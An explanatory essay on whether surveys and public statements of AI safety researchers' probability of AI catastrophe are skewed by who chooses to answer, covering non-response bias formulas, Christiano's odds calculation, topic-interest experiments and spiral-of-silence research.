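# Selection effects in surveys of the AI safety community: are people with high estimates of AI catastrophe more likely to speak up?

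## The surveys, the estimates and the ways a sample can go wrong

Surveys of the AI safety community ask people who work on the dangers of advanced AI how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Journalists and policy writers quote the answers widely. But only some of those invited reply, and fewer still give an estimate publicly under their own name. If those who speak up hold different views from those who don't, the published figures misrepresent the community, and it is not obvious in advance whether they are too high or too low.

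Two surveys published in 2021 produced very different estimates. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, apc and Schuett, 2021) had put a similar question to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and the median answer was about 10%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The August 2020 question also counted deliberate misuse of AI, which ought to have raised its median. Several organisations were on both invitation lists. Differences in wording, chance and differences in who replied may each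 explain part of the gap.

### The community and its number

The AI safety community has no membership list. Narrowly defined, it is the people whose job is to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, through technical research or work on policy and governance. More broadly, it includes the readers, donors and volunteers around them, many of whom meet through the discussion site LessWrong or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Members disagree about who belongs. MIRI, the safety teams inside AI companies, academics and campaigners for a pause in AI development move in partly separate circles, and most machine learning researchers belong to none of them. An invitation list drawn up in one circle will miss people in the others.

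P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. People use it loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never again have any say over what happens to them. A loss of potential is broader still, since humanity might survive in some comfort and yet fall far short of what it could have become. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts from extinction and distinguishes four broad approaches to defining the term, but she often finds no conclusive argument for preferring one definition to another.

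The choice matters because the same people give different numbers when the wording changes. The researchers surveyed by Clarke and his co-authors gave median estimates of about 10% for a catastrophe at any time, about 5% for one within fifty years, and about 25% for one if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent it. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, put 22% on an AI takeover, 20% on most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within the same ten years. A journalist could have quoted any of the three as his p(doom). Selection does not cause these differences, so anyone comparing two surveys has to allow for wording before attributing a gap to the sample.

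An estimate is also distinct from felt certainty, which is how sure a person is that the estimate is right. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured both in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled the audience of a talk at Harvard about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people they could match across two polls, the median estimate before the talk was around 50%, but felt certainty averaged only 2.72 on a five-point scale from a pure guess to a firm, unchangeable view. Someone else may be completely certain of an estimate of 2%. Here, an extreme estimate means one near 0% or near 100%, regardless of how certain the person feels about it.

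### Where the published figures come from

The public learns of p(doom) estimates in four main ways. First, community surveys circulate as open links that anyone can follow. Second, some surveys go to a list of named researchers, as the two surveys of 2021 did. Third, some surveys cover machine learning more broadly. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the results of the latest round. Fourth, some individuals volunteer their estimates. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher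 at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote on X in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

| Source of figures | Who can appear in it | Response rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-link community surveys | Anyone who sees the link and cares to answer | Impossible to compute, because nobody knows how many people saw the link | The reader surveys of LessWrong and of the effective altruism movement |
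| Surveys sent to named researchers | People on the organisers' list | Computable | Clarke and colleagues: 135 researchers invited |
| Surveys of machine learning authors | Anyone who published at the chosen venues | Computable; about 10% in the latest AI Impacts round | Portfolio: median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Public statements by individuals | Anyone willing to speak whom others then quote | None, because nobody issued an invitation | L.A. Times: Hubinger, above 10% within a decade |

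Public statements are the hardest of these to combine because many contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That sounds graver than his 2023 figures, but the difference can't be put in percentage points. Surveys of the same kind can also disagree. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 people, from which the team concluded that AI researchers are not, on the whole, concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts surveyed much the same profession, and its headline result alarmed people.

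### The stages at which selection enters

A selection effect is a difference between a sample and its population that arises from who gets into the sample. To find one, a researcher first has to name the target population, the group that the result is supposed to describe. People in that group drop out at several stages before a figure appears in a newspaper, and at each stage, whether they drop out may or may not be related to their p(doom).

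Selection begins when people choose to work on AI safety. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes those who do as already concerned before they dedicate their careers to the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, so the exact size of the gap means little, though its direction is unsurprising.

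Coverage is the share of the target population that a survey's invitation could reach. Most of Field's safety researchers had come through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so anyone who entered AI safety another way was unlikely to be included. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, but the leading AI companies have been publishing less at the venues it draws on. Researchers at those companies are therefore probably under-represented, according to the survey team, as reported in Portfolio.

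Some of the people reached never take the survey, which is called unit non-response. Each person has a response propensity, the probability that they would answer if asked, and the results can be biased when that propensity rises or falls with their estimate of catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests, without data, that the least speculative-minded experts might have found the whole issue stupid and thrown the earlier expert surveys away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, who later regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. A critic with that experience may well decline the next invitation, and if others do the same, each new round loses some of its sceptics.

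A high response rate does not correct for selection that happened before the survey was given. At the Harvard talk, about 129 of some 180 people present, or 72%, filled in the first poll. Their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given AI Impacts in 2023 on nearly the same question. The audience had selected itself by choosing to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this. They add that their question asked people to assume largely unimpeded AI development, that it offered ranges where AI Impacts had left a blank for a number, and that more than two years had passed, so the tenfold difference does not measure self-selection alone.

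Respondents can also skip the question about extinction. Among machine learning authors, at least, this item non-response seems much smaller than unit non-response, where people don't reply to the survey at all. In the latest AI Impacts round, 1,580 people entered the analysis and 1,489 answered some version of the extinction question. If all of them saw a version of it, about 6% skipped it, whereas roughly 90% of those emailed never replied.

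The last two stages at which people can drop out are when they decide whether to let their answers be published and whether to speak under their own names. A respondent may answer in confidence but refuse publication. After a gathering of leaders in the field in February 2026, the organisers published figures only for the 59 respondents who had agreed to share theirs. Speaking under one's own name exposes a person more. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of the big AI companies and has so far released 12. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the makers concede they found people through their own contacts, that mainly those with something to say agreed, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The series is therefore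 not a reliable poll of the companies, though it includes estimates of the chance of extinction from Geoffrey Irving, who puts it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who says at least 10%.

### Three hypotheses about who speaks

The most common suspicion is that people with high estimates are more likely to speak up. People who expect a catastrophe have more reason to answer a survey about it or warn the public than people who think the topic is silly. If so, the published median and mean are both too high.

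A rival hypothesis is that people with extreme estimates, whether high or low, are more likely to speak up. The best-known public figures fit this pattern. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who regards it as effectively zero. Field's respondents also fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and a survey that attracted mainly people with firm views on either side would produce two camps even if most of the profession were undecided. The effect on the average depends on how many people are at each extreme. Among the machine learning authors in the latest AI Impacts round, about half gave less than 10%, and only 26% gave 25% or more. If estimates in the population are distributed similarly, far more people are near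 zero than near certainty, and overrepresenting both groups by the same factor would lower the published median. A clearer sign of this selection effect would be too wide a spread, with too few answers in the middle.

It is also possible that people with high estimates speak up less, because a high number sounds cranky and can hurt their standing with colleagues or employers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued for something like this in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours publicly put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. On Bensinger's reading of private correspondence, more than 80% of specialists at the time put at least one route to existential catastrophe above 10%. Later evidence better supports a weaker claim. In the 2021 survey with the 30% median, 11 of 19 researchers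 (58%) at the organisations he had in mind gave an estimate above 10% on a comparable question. That is well short of 80%, but it is still a majority above the range 80,000 Hours had published.

More recently, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his post. He had close access, but he was making a case against his former employers and named no one.

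Different hypotheses can hold at different stages. An anonymous form is easy and safe to fill in and may attract worried people, while having to make a statement under their own names may deter them. None of the hypotheses follows from the observation that safety researchers give higher estimates than other experts, because that difference concerns who joins the field, not which members speak up.

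### Two uses of a survey

How much a selection effect matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the figure. If the reader wants to know what the community believes, selection into the community is not an error, because the people who joined, with whatever worries they have, are the population being described. Any selection after joining is still a source of error, from gaps in the invitation list to answers that respondents withhold.

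The other use treats the survey as evidence about the risk itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does this when it argues that the substantial probabilities given by knowledgeable experts are a reason to take catastrophic scenarios seriously. The main problem for this use is selection in who joins the field. Even if every safety researcher answered honestly and in full, giving a perfect description of the field's views, the answers would still come from people many of whom took up the work because they already thought the risk was high. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared the practice to citing the theism of most philosophers of religion as though it showed that most philosophers are theists. The comparison is partly fair, but it does not show that the specialists are wrong. They have usually thought about the question for longer than anyone else, and a small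 sample of the best-informed could be better evidence about the risk than a representative sample.

Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts, and took this as a reason to explain those concepts better. The same correlation would appear if people who were never worried had seen no point in reading the literature. Career changes can also distort comparisons between groups. A professional forecaster who comes to think the danger is serious may leave to work on AI safety, and the difference in concern between specialists and forecasters would then partly reflect who changed jobs.

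## How much a difference in willingness to answer moves the result

If people worried about AI catastrophe answer surveys about it more readily than sceptics, the right correction could be to take one percentage point off the published estimate or to cut it in half, depending on how much more willing the worried people are and how many of them there are. The correction also depends on the statistic, since the same selection can raise the mean by ten points and leave the median unchanged.

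### Two formulas for non-response bias

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, begin with a simplifying assumption: everyone in the target population either always answers surveys or never does. The bias of the published mean is then approximately

bias = (M / N) × (Ȳr − Ȳm)

Here N is the number of people in the target population and M is the number who never answer, so M / N is the non-response rate. Ȳr is the mean answer of the people who respond, and Ȳm is the mean answer the others would have given. A positive bias means the published figure is too high.

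The worked example concerns what households spend on clothing in a quarter. Respondents average $201. If 5% of households don't answer and those households average $228, the published mean is only $1.35 too low. If 40% don't answer and they average $501, it is $120 too low, an error of 37%. A survey with a much lower response rate can still be closer to the truth. With 40% non-response and a $228 average among non-respondents, the error is $10.80, but with 5% non-response and a $501 average, it is $15.

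In the latest AI Impacts round, about 90% of the people invited didn't reply, so the bias is about nine tenths of the gap between the respondents' mean and the mean the others would have given. The respondents' mean was 18.3%. If the people who didn't reply would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone invited would be just under 11%. If they would have averaged 18%, the low response rate barely biased the result. Knowing the response rate doesn't help to choose between these two cases.

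The second formula drops the assumption that people are fixed as respondents or non-respondents. Groves and Couper compare each person's decision to the toss of a weighted coin, with the weight differing from person to person. That weight is the response propensity, written ρ, and the bias becomes approximately

bias = Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

Y is a person's answer, and ρ̄ is the mean propensity, which is also the expected response rate. Cov(ρ, Y), the covariance of ρ and Y, is the average over the whole population of each person's distance from the mean propensity multiplied by their distance from the mean answer. It is positive when people with higher estimates are more likely to respond. Survey methodologists usually credit this formula to the Dutch statistician Jelke Bethlehem. It follows from the fact that each person counts towards the result in proportion to ρ, so the expected mean among respondents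 is the average of ρ × Y divided by ρ̄. Subtracting the population mean of Y leaves the covariance divided by ρ̄.

The bias depends on how willing some people are to respond relative to others. If people's propensity to respond is unrelated to their answers, the covariance between the two is zero and so is the bias, even at a response rate of 5%. If everyone becomes half as likely to respond, the covariance and the mean propensity both halve, so the bias stays the same.

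### The odds rule and Christiano's calculation

Many headlines about p(doom) report a share, such as the share of researchers who put at least 10% on extinction. For shares there is a simpler rule. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is worried, that unworried people answer with probability q, and that worried people are k times as likely to answer, with probability kq. Among everyone invited, the worried respondents then make up a fraction kqp and the unworried respondents a fraction q(1 − p). Dividing one by the other removes q. With s for the share of respondents who are worried,

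s / (1 − s) = k × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the observed odds and p / (1 − p) is the true odds, so the true odds equal the observed odds divided by k.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 AI Impacts results on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey, and in January 2024 Paul Christiano calculated how large the resulting bias could be. Depending on the question, between a third and a half of respondents had given a probability of 10% or more to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Christiano used 40% for this share.

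If 40% of respondents are worried, the observed odds are 2 to 3. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true odds are 2 to 9 and the true share is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. If they were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share is about 31%, and if the unworried were 1.5 times as likely, it is 50%. Christiano thought a factor of 1.5 in either direction was about right as a starting assumption, and that a factor of three was implausibly large. He would have been "pretty surprised" even if worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, which would put the true share at 25%.

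About 15% of those invited answered in 2023. With k = 3, a third of the worried researchers and 11% of the others would have answered. With k = 1.5, the rates would have been about 20% and 13%, a difference that nobody running the survey would notice.

The rule also gives the value of k at which a majority disappears, which is simply the observed odds. Among the researchers surveyed in 2021 at the organisations Rob Bensinger had in mind, 11 of 19 gave an estimate above 10%. The odds are 11 to 8, so a k of about 1.4 would be enough to turn that majority into an artefact of who replied. (With 19 people, chance could do the same.)

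Selection effects at successive stages multiply. If worried people are 1.5 times as likely to be on the invitation list, 1.5 times as likely to answer once invited, and 1.5 times as likely to let the organisers publish their answer, the combined k is about 3.4. Christiano's doubts about a threefold effect concerned only the decision to answer, so a reader can accept them and still think that a figure subject to selection at several stages is very inaccurate.

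He also argued that non-response distorts comparisons less, for instance between two questions or two years. That holds as long as k stays the same, because it then cancels out of the ratio between the two odds. But suppose that 20% of a profession is worried in two different years. In the first year, everyone is equally willing to answer and the survey finds 20%. By the second year, some of the critics have stopped answering, k has risen to 1.5, and the survey finds 27%, although nobody has changed their mind.

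Comparing two groups carries the same risk, as Groves and Couper show with employment rates. In their example, 50% of respondents in one group and 30% in the other have jobs, and non-respondents in both groups are 40 points more likely to have one. If 5% of the first group and half of the second don't respond, the true rates are 52% and 50%, so non-response accounts for 18 points of the 20-point difference between respondents. Non-response could likewise explain part of a gap between safety researchers and other machine learning researchers whenever the two groups responded at different rates.

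### What happens to means, medians and tails

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 25 put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%, 50 put it at 15%, and 25 put it at 80%. The mean estimate is 27.75% and the median is 15%.

| Who answers more readily | Mean | Median | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all equally willing | 27.75% | 15% | 25% |
| The 80% group, by a factor of two | 38.2% | 15% | 40% |
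| The 1% group and the 80% group, both by a factor of two | 32% | 15% | 33% |

If the top group answers with probability 40% and everyone else with probability 20%, on average 5 people from the bottom group, 10 from the middle and 10 from the top respond. Their mean estimate is 38.2%, compared with 24.3% for the 75 people who don't respond. Multiplying the non-response rate of 0.75 by the gap of 13.9 points gives a bias of 10.45 points, and the covariance formula gives the same figure.

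When people at both ends are twice as willing to answer, the mean still rises, because 80% lies much further from the middle than 1% does. This selection therefore looks like mild alarmism to anyone who reads only the mean. The middle group shrinks from half of the population to a third of the respondents.

The median stays at 15% in all three rows because so many people give exactly that answer. It would move only if the top group became more than three times as willing to respond as the rest, and then it would jump to 80%. Real answers are more spread out, so the median usually shifts gradually. If everyone above the true median is twice as likely to respond as everyone below it, the published median falls at about the 63rd percentile of the population. It can't pass the 75th percentile, however much more willing the upper half is. A mean has no such limit, and in p(doom) surveys a minority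 of high answers already pulls it well above the median.

A difference in willingness to answer distorts small shares proportionally more than large ones. If people who hold a view are twice as likely to respond as everyone else, an observed share of 40% corresponds to a true share of 25%, and an observed 5% to one of 2.6%, about half the observed figure. A claim that one researcher in twenty considers catastrophe nearly certain is therefore more sensitive to this bias than a claim about the typical researcher, even when both come from the same survey.

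### Why a larger sample does not help

Neither of the two bias formulas contains the number of respondents. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained what this implies for very large samples by splitting the error of a sample mean into three factors:

ȳ − Ȳ = r × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The left side is the sample mean minus the population mean. On the right, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which measures how much people disagree. The factor r is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample (1 if they are, 0 if not).

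In the invented population, with the top group twice as willing to answer, f is 0.25, the square root of (1 − f)/f is 1.73, σ is 30.7 points and the correlation r is only about 0.20. Multiplying the square root, σ and r gives the same error as before, 10.45 points. If the population were a thousand times larger, with the same mixture of views and the same propensities to answer, the survey would collect 25,000 answers instead of 25, but f, r and σ would not change, so the error would be the same.

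The margin of error shrinks as the number of respondents grows. With 25 respondents, the usual calculation gives a range of about 14 points either side of 38.2%, which is wide enough to include the true mean. With 250, the range is about 4 points either side, and the true mean lies outside it. An estimate from those 25,000 answers has about the same typical error as one from a random sample of nine people.

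Random sampling avoids this problem because only chance determines r. A random sample's r is typically tiny and shrinks as the population grows, which is why a thousand randomly chosen people can represent a town or a country about equally well. When people choose for themselves whether to answer, r reflects a real difference in willingness and doesn't shrink as the population grows. Studying a few of the people who didn't answer can sometimes reveal the bias. In the clothing example with 40% non-response and the $300 gap, Groves and Couper calculate that seven non-respondents would be enough.

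### How large the difference is in practice

The arithmetic works for any k, so the argument depends on which values are realistic. Survey researchers have mostly approached this by asking whether interest in a topic makes people more likely to take part. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for answering a survey. However, the respondents were describing their own motives, and a motive that nearly everyone reports can't distinguish people who answer from people who don't.

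Experiments are more informative. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) sent surveys on five topics to samples from five populations with known links to those topics, and gave money to only some of the people. They wanted to test whether people interested in a topic are more likely to respond, whether payment weakens that tendency, and whether the difference distorts the results. Interest did raise participation, according to Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026) in *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics*. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which leaving political content out of the invitation raised the response rate, presumably because the topic put people off.

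The clearest case of a survey's topic distorting its results is a mail experiment published in 2006, in which Groves and colleagues told some people that the survey was about bird-watching and others that it was about the design of shopping malls. Members of the American Birding Association answered the bird survey at much higher rates than the general public or donors to the World Wildlife Fund did. Among the donors who answered, those who had received the bird version were much more likely to report having gone bird-watching in the past year. Including $2 in the envelope weakened this link. But Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009) note in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* that this was the only one of several such experiments in which the apparent topic had a significant effect.

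Their own experiment found almost no sign that people are more likely to answer surveys on topics that interest them. They surveyed 3,000 members of two web panels, including questions about guns and crime, and a month later invited all of them to a second survey that seemed unrelated. The invitation described it at random as being about crime prevention or gun control, and named one of three fictitious sponsors, including a gun owners' coalition and a coalition for victims of gun violence. Response rates were 67.8% for the crime version and 67.0% for the gun version, and interest in the assigned topic did not predict who took part.

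The first survey had recorded everyone's views, so one can compute k for several groups from the published shares. People from households with a gun were about 1.06 times as likely to answer the second survey as people from households without one. Liberals and conservatives together were about 1.07 times as likely to answer as moderates, and about 1.15 times as likely when the gun owners' coalition was the sponsor. This higher response among liberals and conservatives is small but fits the hypothesis about extreme estimates. It may also be chance, since the team found only slightly more significant differences of this kind than chance alone would produce.

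The same experiment suggests that a wide spread of answers can arise without selection. Much the same people took part whoever the sponsor was, but under the two partisan sponsors, those who had favoured gun control in the first survey tended to favour it more in the second, and those who had opposed it tended to oppose it more. This result fell just short of statistical significance.

Studies outside the literature on survey topics also mostly point to modest values. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a Pew Research Center comparison of a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. Near the middle of the scale, 8 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4. In Belgium, a health survey with a 61%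 response rate put the share of people in poor health 19% lower than a near-complete census did, which implies that healthier people were at least 1.2 times as likely to take part. Groves and Peytcheva's review of 59 studies found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its bias.

According to the same chapter, however, people who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, even within demographic groups, so ordinary weighting can't remove the difference. Whatever leads people to volunteer for a cause may also lead them to answer surveys about it. If the most active members of the AI safety community are also the most worried, this tendency alone would raise the published estimates of catastrophe.

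### Is a twofold effect implausible?

Most of this evidence supports Christiano's scepticism about large effects, at least for the survey he was discussing. The invitation described the survey as being about "progress in AI" and did not mention extinction. AI Impacts also paid participants, and Christiano argued that payment makes people's opinions matter less to whether they respond, as the $2 did in the bird-watching experiment. The largest demographic differences in that survey, such as those between academia and industry or between junior and senior authors, were only about 1.5-fold.

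A weaker part of his case relies partly on the size of correlations in other fields, and on the idea that a twofold effect would create a serious "piranha problem". This is the problem that many separate factors can't all have a large influence on the same behaviour, because the influences would interfere with one another, as piranhas in one tank would eat each other. But when few people respond, a twofold effect requires only a small correlation. With a 15% response rate and an observed share of 40%, k = 2 means that 24% of worried researchers answered and 12% of the others. The correlation between being worried and answering is then about 0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in who responds. Many factors of that size could affect response at once. A threefold effect would need a correlation of about 0.24, which is less plausible for an opinion that the invitation didn't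 mention.

His argument also applies poorly to surveys that announce their subject. An invitation to state one's probability of existential catastrophe from AI is more like the bird-watching letter than like an invitation to a survey on "progress in AI". Machine learning researchers range from indifferent to deeply concerned, and their interest in the subject probably rises with their concern, so a k of 2 would not be surprising. The link is weaker within the safety community. A researcher who has spent five years on the problem and puts the risk at 5% may find the question as interesting as a colleague who puts it at 80%, and so be just as likely to answer.

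## Felt certainty and the willingness to voice an opinion

Two researchers who care equally about p(doom) may still differ in how willing they are to state an estimate, depending on how sure they are of it and whether their colleagues share it. Studies in psychology and communication suggest that the people who stay quiet are mainly those who are unsure of their view and feel outnumbered. In some places those will be the people worried about AI catastrophe, and in others the sceptics.

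### Estimate, extremity and certainty

People with opposite, extreme estimates of p(doom), such as 1% and 99%, can be equally sure of them. Of two people who say 50%, one may mean that she has no idea, while the other has spent two years on the arguments and would defend 50% against anyone proposing 20% or 80%. A survey that asks only for the number records the same answer from both.

Felt certainty is how sure people are of their estimate, not how extreme the estimate is. A person who says 99% is nearly sure what will happen, but may be unsure that 99% is the right estimate. One way to tell the two apart is to ask how far the estimate would move after a day of discussion with a well-informed opponent. Someone who has barely thought about AI, and says 1% because predictions of the end of the world have always failed, might move to 10%, while someone who took two years to reach 50% might not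 move at all.

Certainty affects what people do even when their position stays the same. The psychologist Kenneth DeMarree says he is less likely to vote for a candidate he likes but feels unsure about than for one he likes just as much and feels sure about (University at Buffalo, 2020). People tend to be more certain on issues that matter to them personally, that they have thought about carefully or that they connect with their morals. All three apply to many AI safety researchers, whatever their estimates. Interested people can still feel unsure, though, as the Harvard audience's fairly low certainty shows. Some people are also more certain than others across topics, and this tendency is fairly stable over time, so part of anyone's certainty about p(doom) may have little to do with AI.

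Whether an estimate is unusual depends on the group. An estimate of 10% was well below the median at the Harvard talk but equal to the median among the machine learning authors in the latest AI Impacts survey. It is not extreme in either group, but someone who held it would feel outnumbered only at the talk. Research on why people keep their opinions to themselves has focused on this feeling of being outnumbered.

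### How the spiral of silence works

The best-known theory comes from the West German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), she assumed that most people fear isolation more than being wrong. She relied on experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after everyone else in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. About a fifth of them were not swayed, and her theory concerns the rest.

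Because people fear isolation, they pay attention to which opinions around them are common and which are gaining support. People who see their own view gaining support talk about it freely, while those who see theirs losing support become less sure of themselves and talk less. Since people judge the balance of opinion by what they hear, the losing view seems less common than it is. More of the people who hold it then stop speaking, which makes it seem even less common. As a result, a view can appear to have lost the argument even though most of the people who held it still do.

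To test this, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans whether they would like to join in if other passengers on a long train journey started to discuss a controversial subject. Across several political and social topics, 36% said yes and 51% said no. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have joined the conversation, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. In the previous section's notation, k was about 1.9. The opponents of socialism made up 63% of the two groups combined but only 47% of those willing to talk, so anyone judging by the conversation would have thought they were the minority.

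The gap between supporters and opponents of socialism remained when Noelle-Neumann took interest in politics into account. Among people interested in politics, 67% of supporters were willing to talk, against 43% of opponents. Among the rest, the figures were 34% and 16%. Her figures also show that interest mattered more than being on the winning side, since interested people on the losing side were more willing to talk than uninterested people on the winning side.

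Noelle-Neumann thought the expected trend in opinion matters more than the present balance. In January 1971, West Germans were about evenly divided over whether to recognise East Germany, and each camp was inclined to think it had the majority. But 70% of supporters expected support for recognition to grow over the next twelve months, whereas only 29% of opponents expected opposition to grow. She attributed the left's generally greater outspokenness to such expectations. By the same reasoning, a researcher with a high p(doom) in a sceptical field may speak up readily if she believes the field is moving towards her view.

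Two of Noelle-Neumann's twelve topics did not fit her theory. People who opposed the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and people who wanted more influence for the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were clear minorities of 17% to 25%, but they were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who will neither conform nor keep quiet. According to Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, *Spiral of Silence*, she later added a second exception, the avant-garde, meaning intellectuals and reformers who put up with isolation because they believe they are ahead of their time. That description would suit some of the people who warned about AI when few others took the subject seriously. The psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that these exceptions were an afterthought, added to cover cases where the theory fails.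 His objection has force as long as nobody can identify the hard core in advance.

### The size of the effect

In 1997 Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies that compared how much support people saw for their opinion with how willing they said they were to voice it. According to Griffin, the average correlation was only 0.05. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a larger meta-analysis by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. The relationship was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which are those they encounter in their own lives.

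Converting these correlations makes them easier to compare with the values of k in the previous section. Suppose half of a population feel they are in the majority, the other half feel they are in the minority, and half of the whole population speak up.

| Correlation | Speak up if they feel in the majority | Speak up if they feel in the minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (17 studies, 1997) | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.1 |
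| 0.10 (66 studies, 2018) | 55% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.34 (close contacts, obtrusive issues) | 67% | 33% | 2.0 |

The ratio is higher when fewer people speak up. If 15% of people speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 18.6% of those who feel they are in the majority do so, compared with 11.4% of the others, a ratio of 1.6. Few members of the AI safety community have ever published an estimate under their own name, so even the modest average effect could noticeably change the mix of public estimates.

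The average may also be too low, because most of these studies asked what people would do on an imaginary train or in a similar situation. Griffin describes an experiment by Scheufele, Shanahan and Lee that replaced the imaginary conversation with a real invitation to a group discussion about biotechnology. The perceived opinion climate then predicted people's willingness much better than in the 17 earlier studies. Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, also mention the suspicion that hypothetical questions explain the weak results. They add that most studies look at a single moment, so they can miss a process that takes years. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* is an exception. It followed opinions on unemployment through three rounds of a survey and compared changes in the perceived climate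 with changes in how readily people spoke. The results supported the theory's prediction about change over time.

The evidence that people stay silent is stronger than the evidence about why. Griffin points out that Noelle-Neumann seldom measured whether people who kept quiet were more afraid of isolation than people who spoke. The quiet people may have been shy, bored or unwilling to embarrass anyone. Asch's results also limit what fear of isolation can explain, since participants could withstand group pressure when just one other person agreed with them. A worried engineer at a sceptical company may therefore speak up if just one colleague shares the worry.

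### The people whose opinion counts

Noelle-Neumann thought that people most fear the anonymous public, whose opinion they learn mainly from the mass media. Later research gives more weight to people they know. Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022), in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks*, draw on the meta-analysis of 66 studies to argue that feeling in the minority silences people more in front of close contacts than in front of strangers. Strangers may disagree with a person more often, but losing their approval does little harm. Eilders and colleagues also note that deviant opinions posted online are persistent and easy to find. A future employer could therefore read an estimate that a researcher posts on a forum today.

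A survey of 1,801 adults, described by The Living Library, covered Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. According to a summary by the Benton Institute, people who felt that their coworkers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation on the subject at work. This ratio is much larger than the average effect implies, perhaps because a disagreement at work can affect a person's career as well as their friendships. But this was again stated willingness, and people may assume that their coworkers agree with them because they already talk to each other.

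The opinions people see on a web page can differ from those they know are common elsewhere. In *Polls Versus Commenters*, Nekmat (2019) tested how this affects commenting in an experiment with 414 students in Singapore on a contentious gay-rights issue. He varied whether poll results and forum comments agreed with each student's view. Having commenters agree with them made students more likely to comment, but having the polls agree made no difference overall. Students were especially likely to comment when the forum agreed with them and the polls did not.

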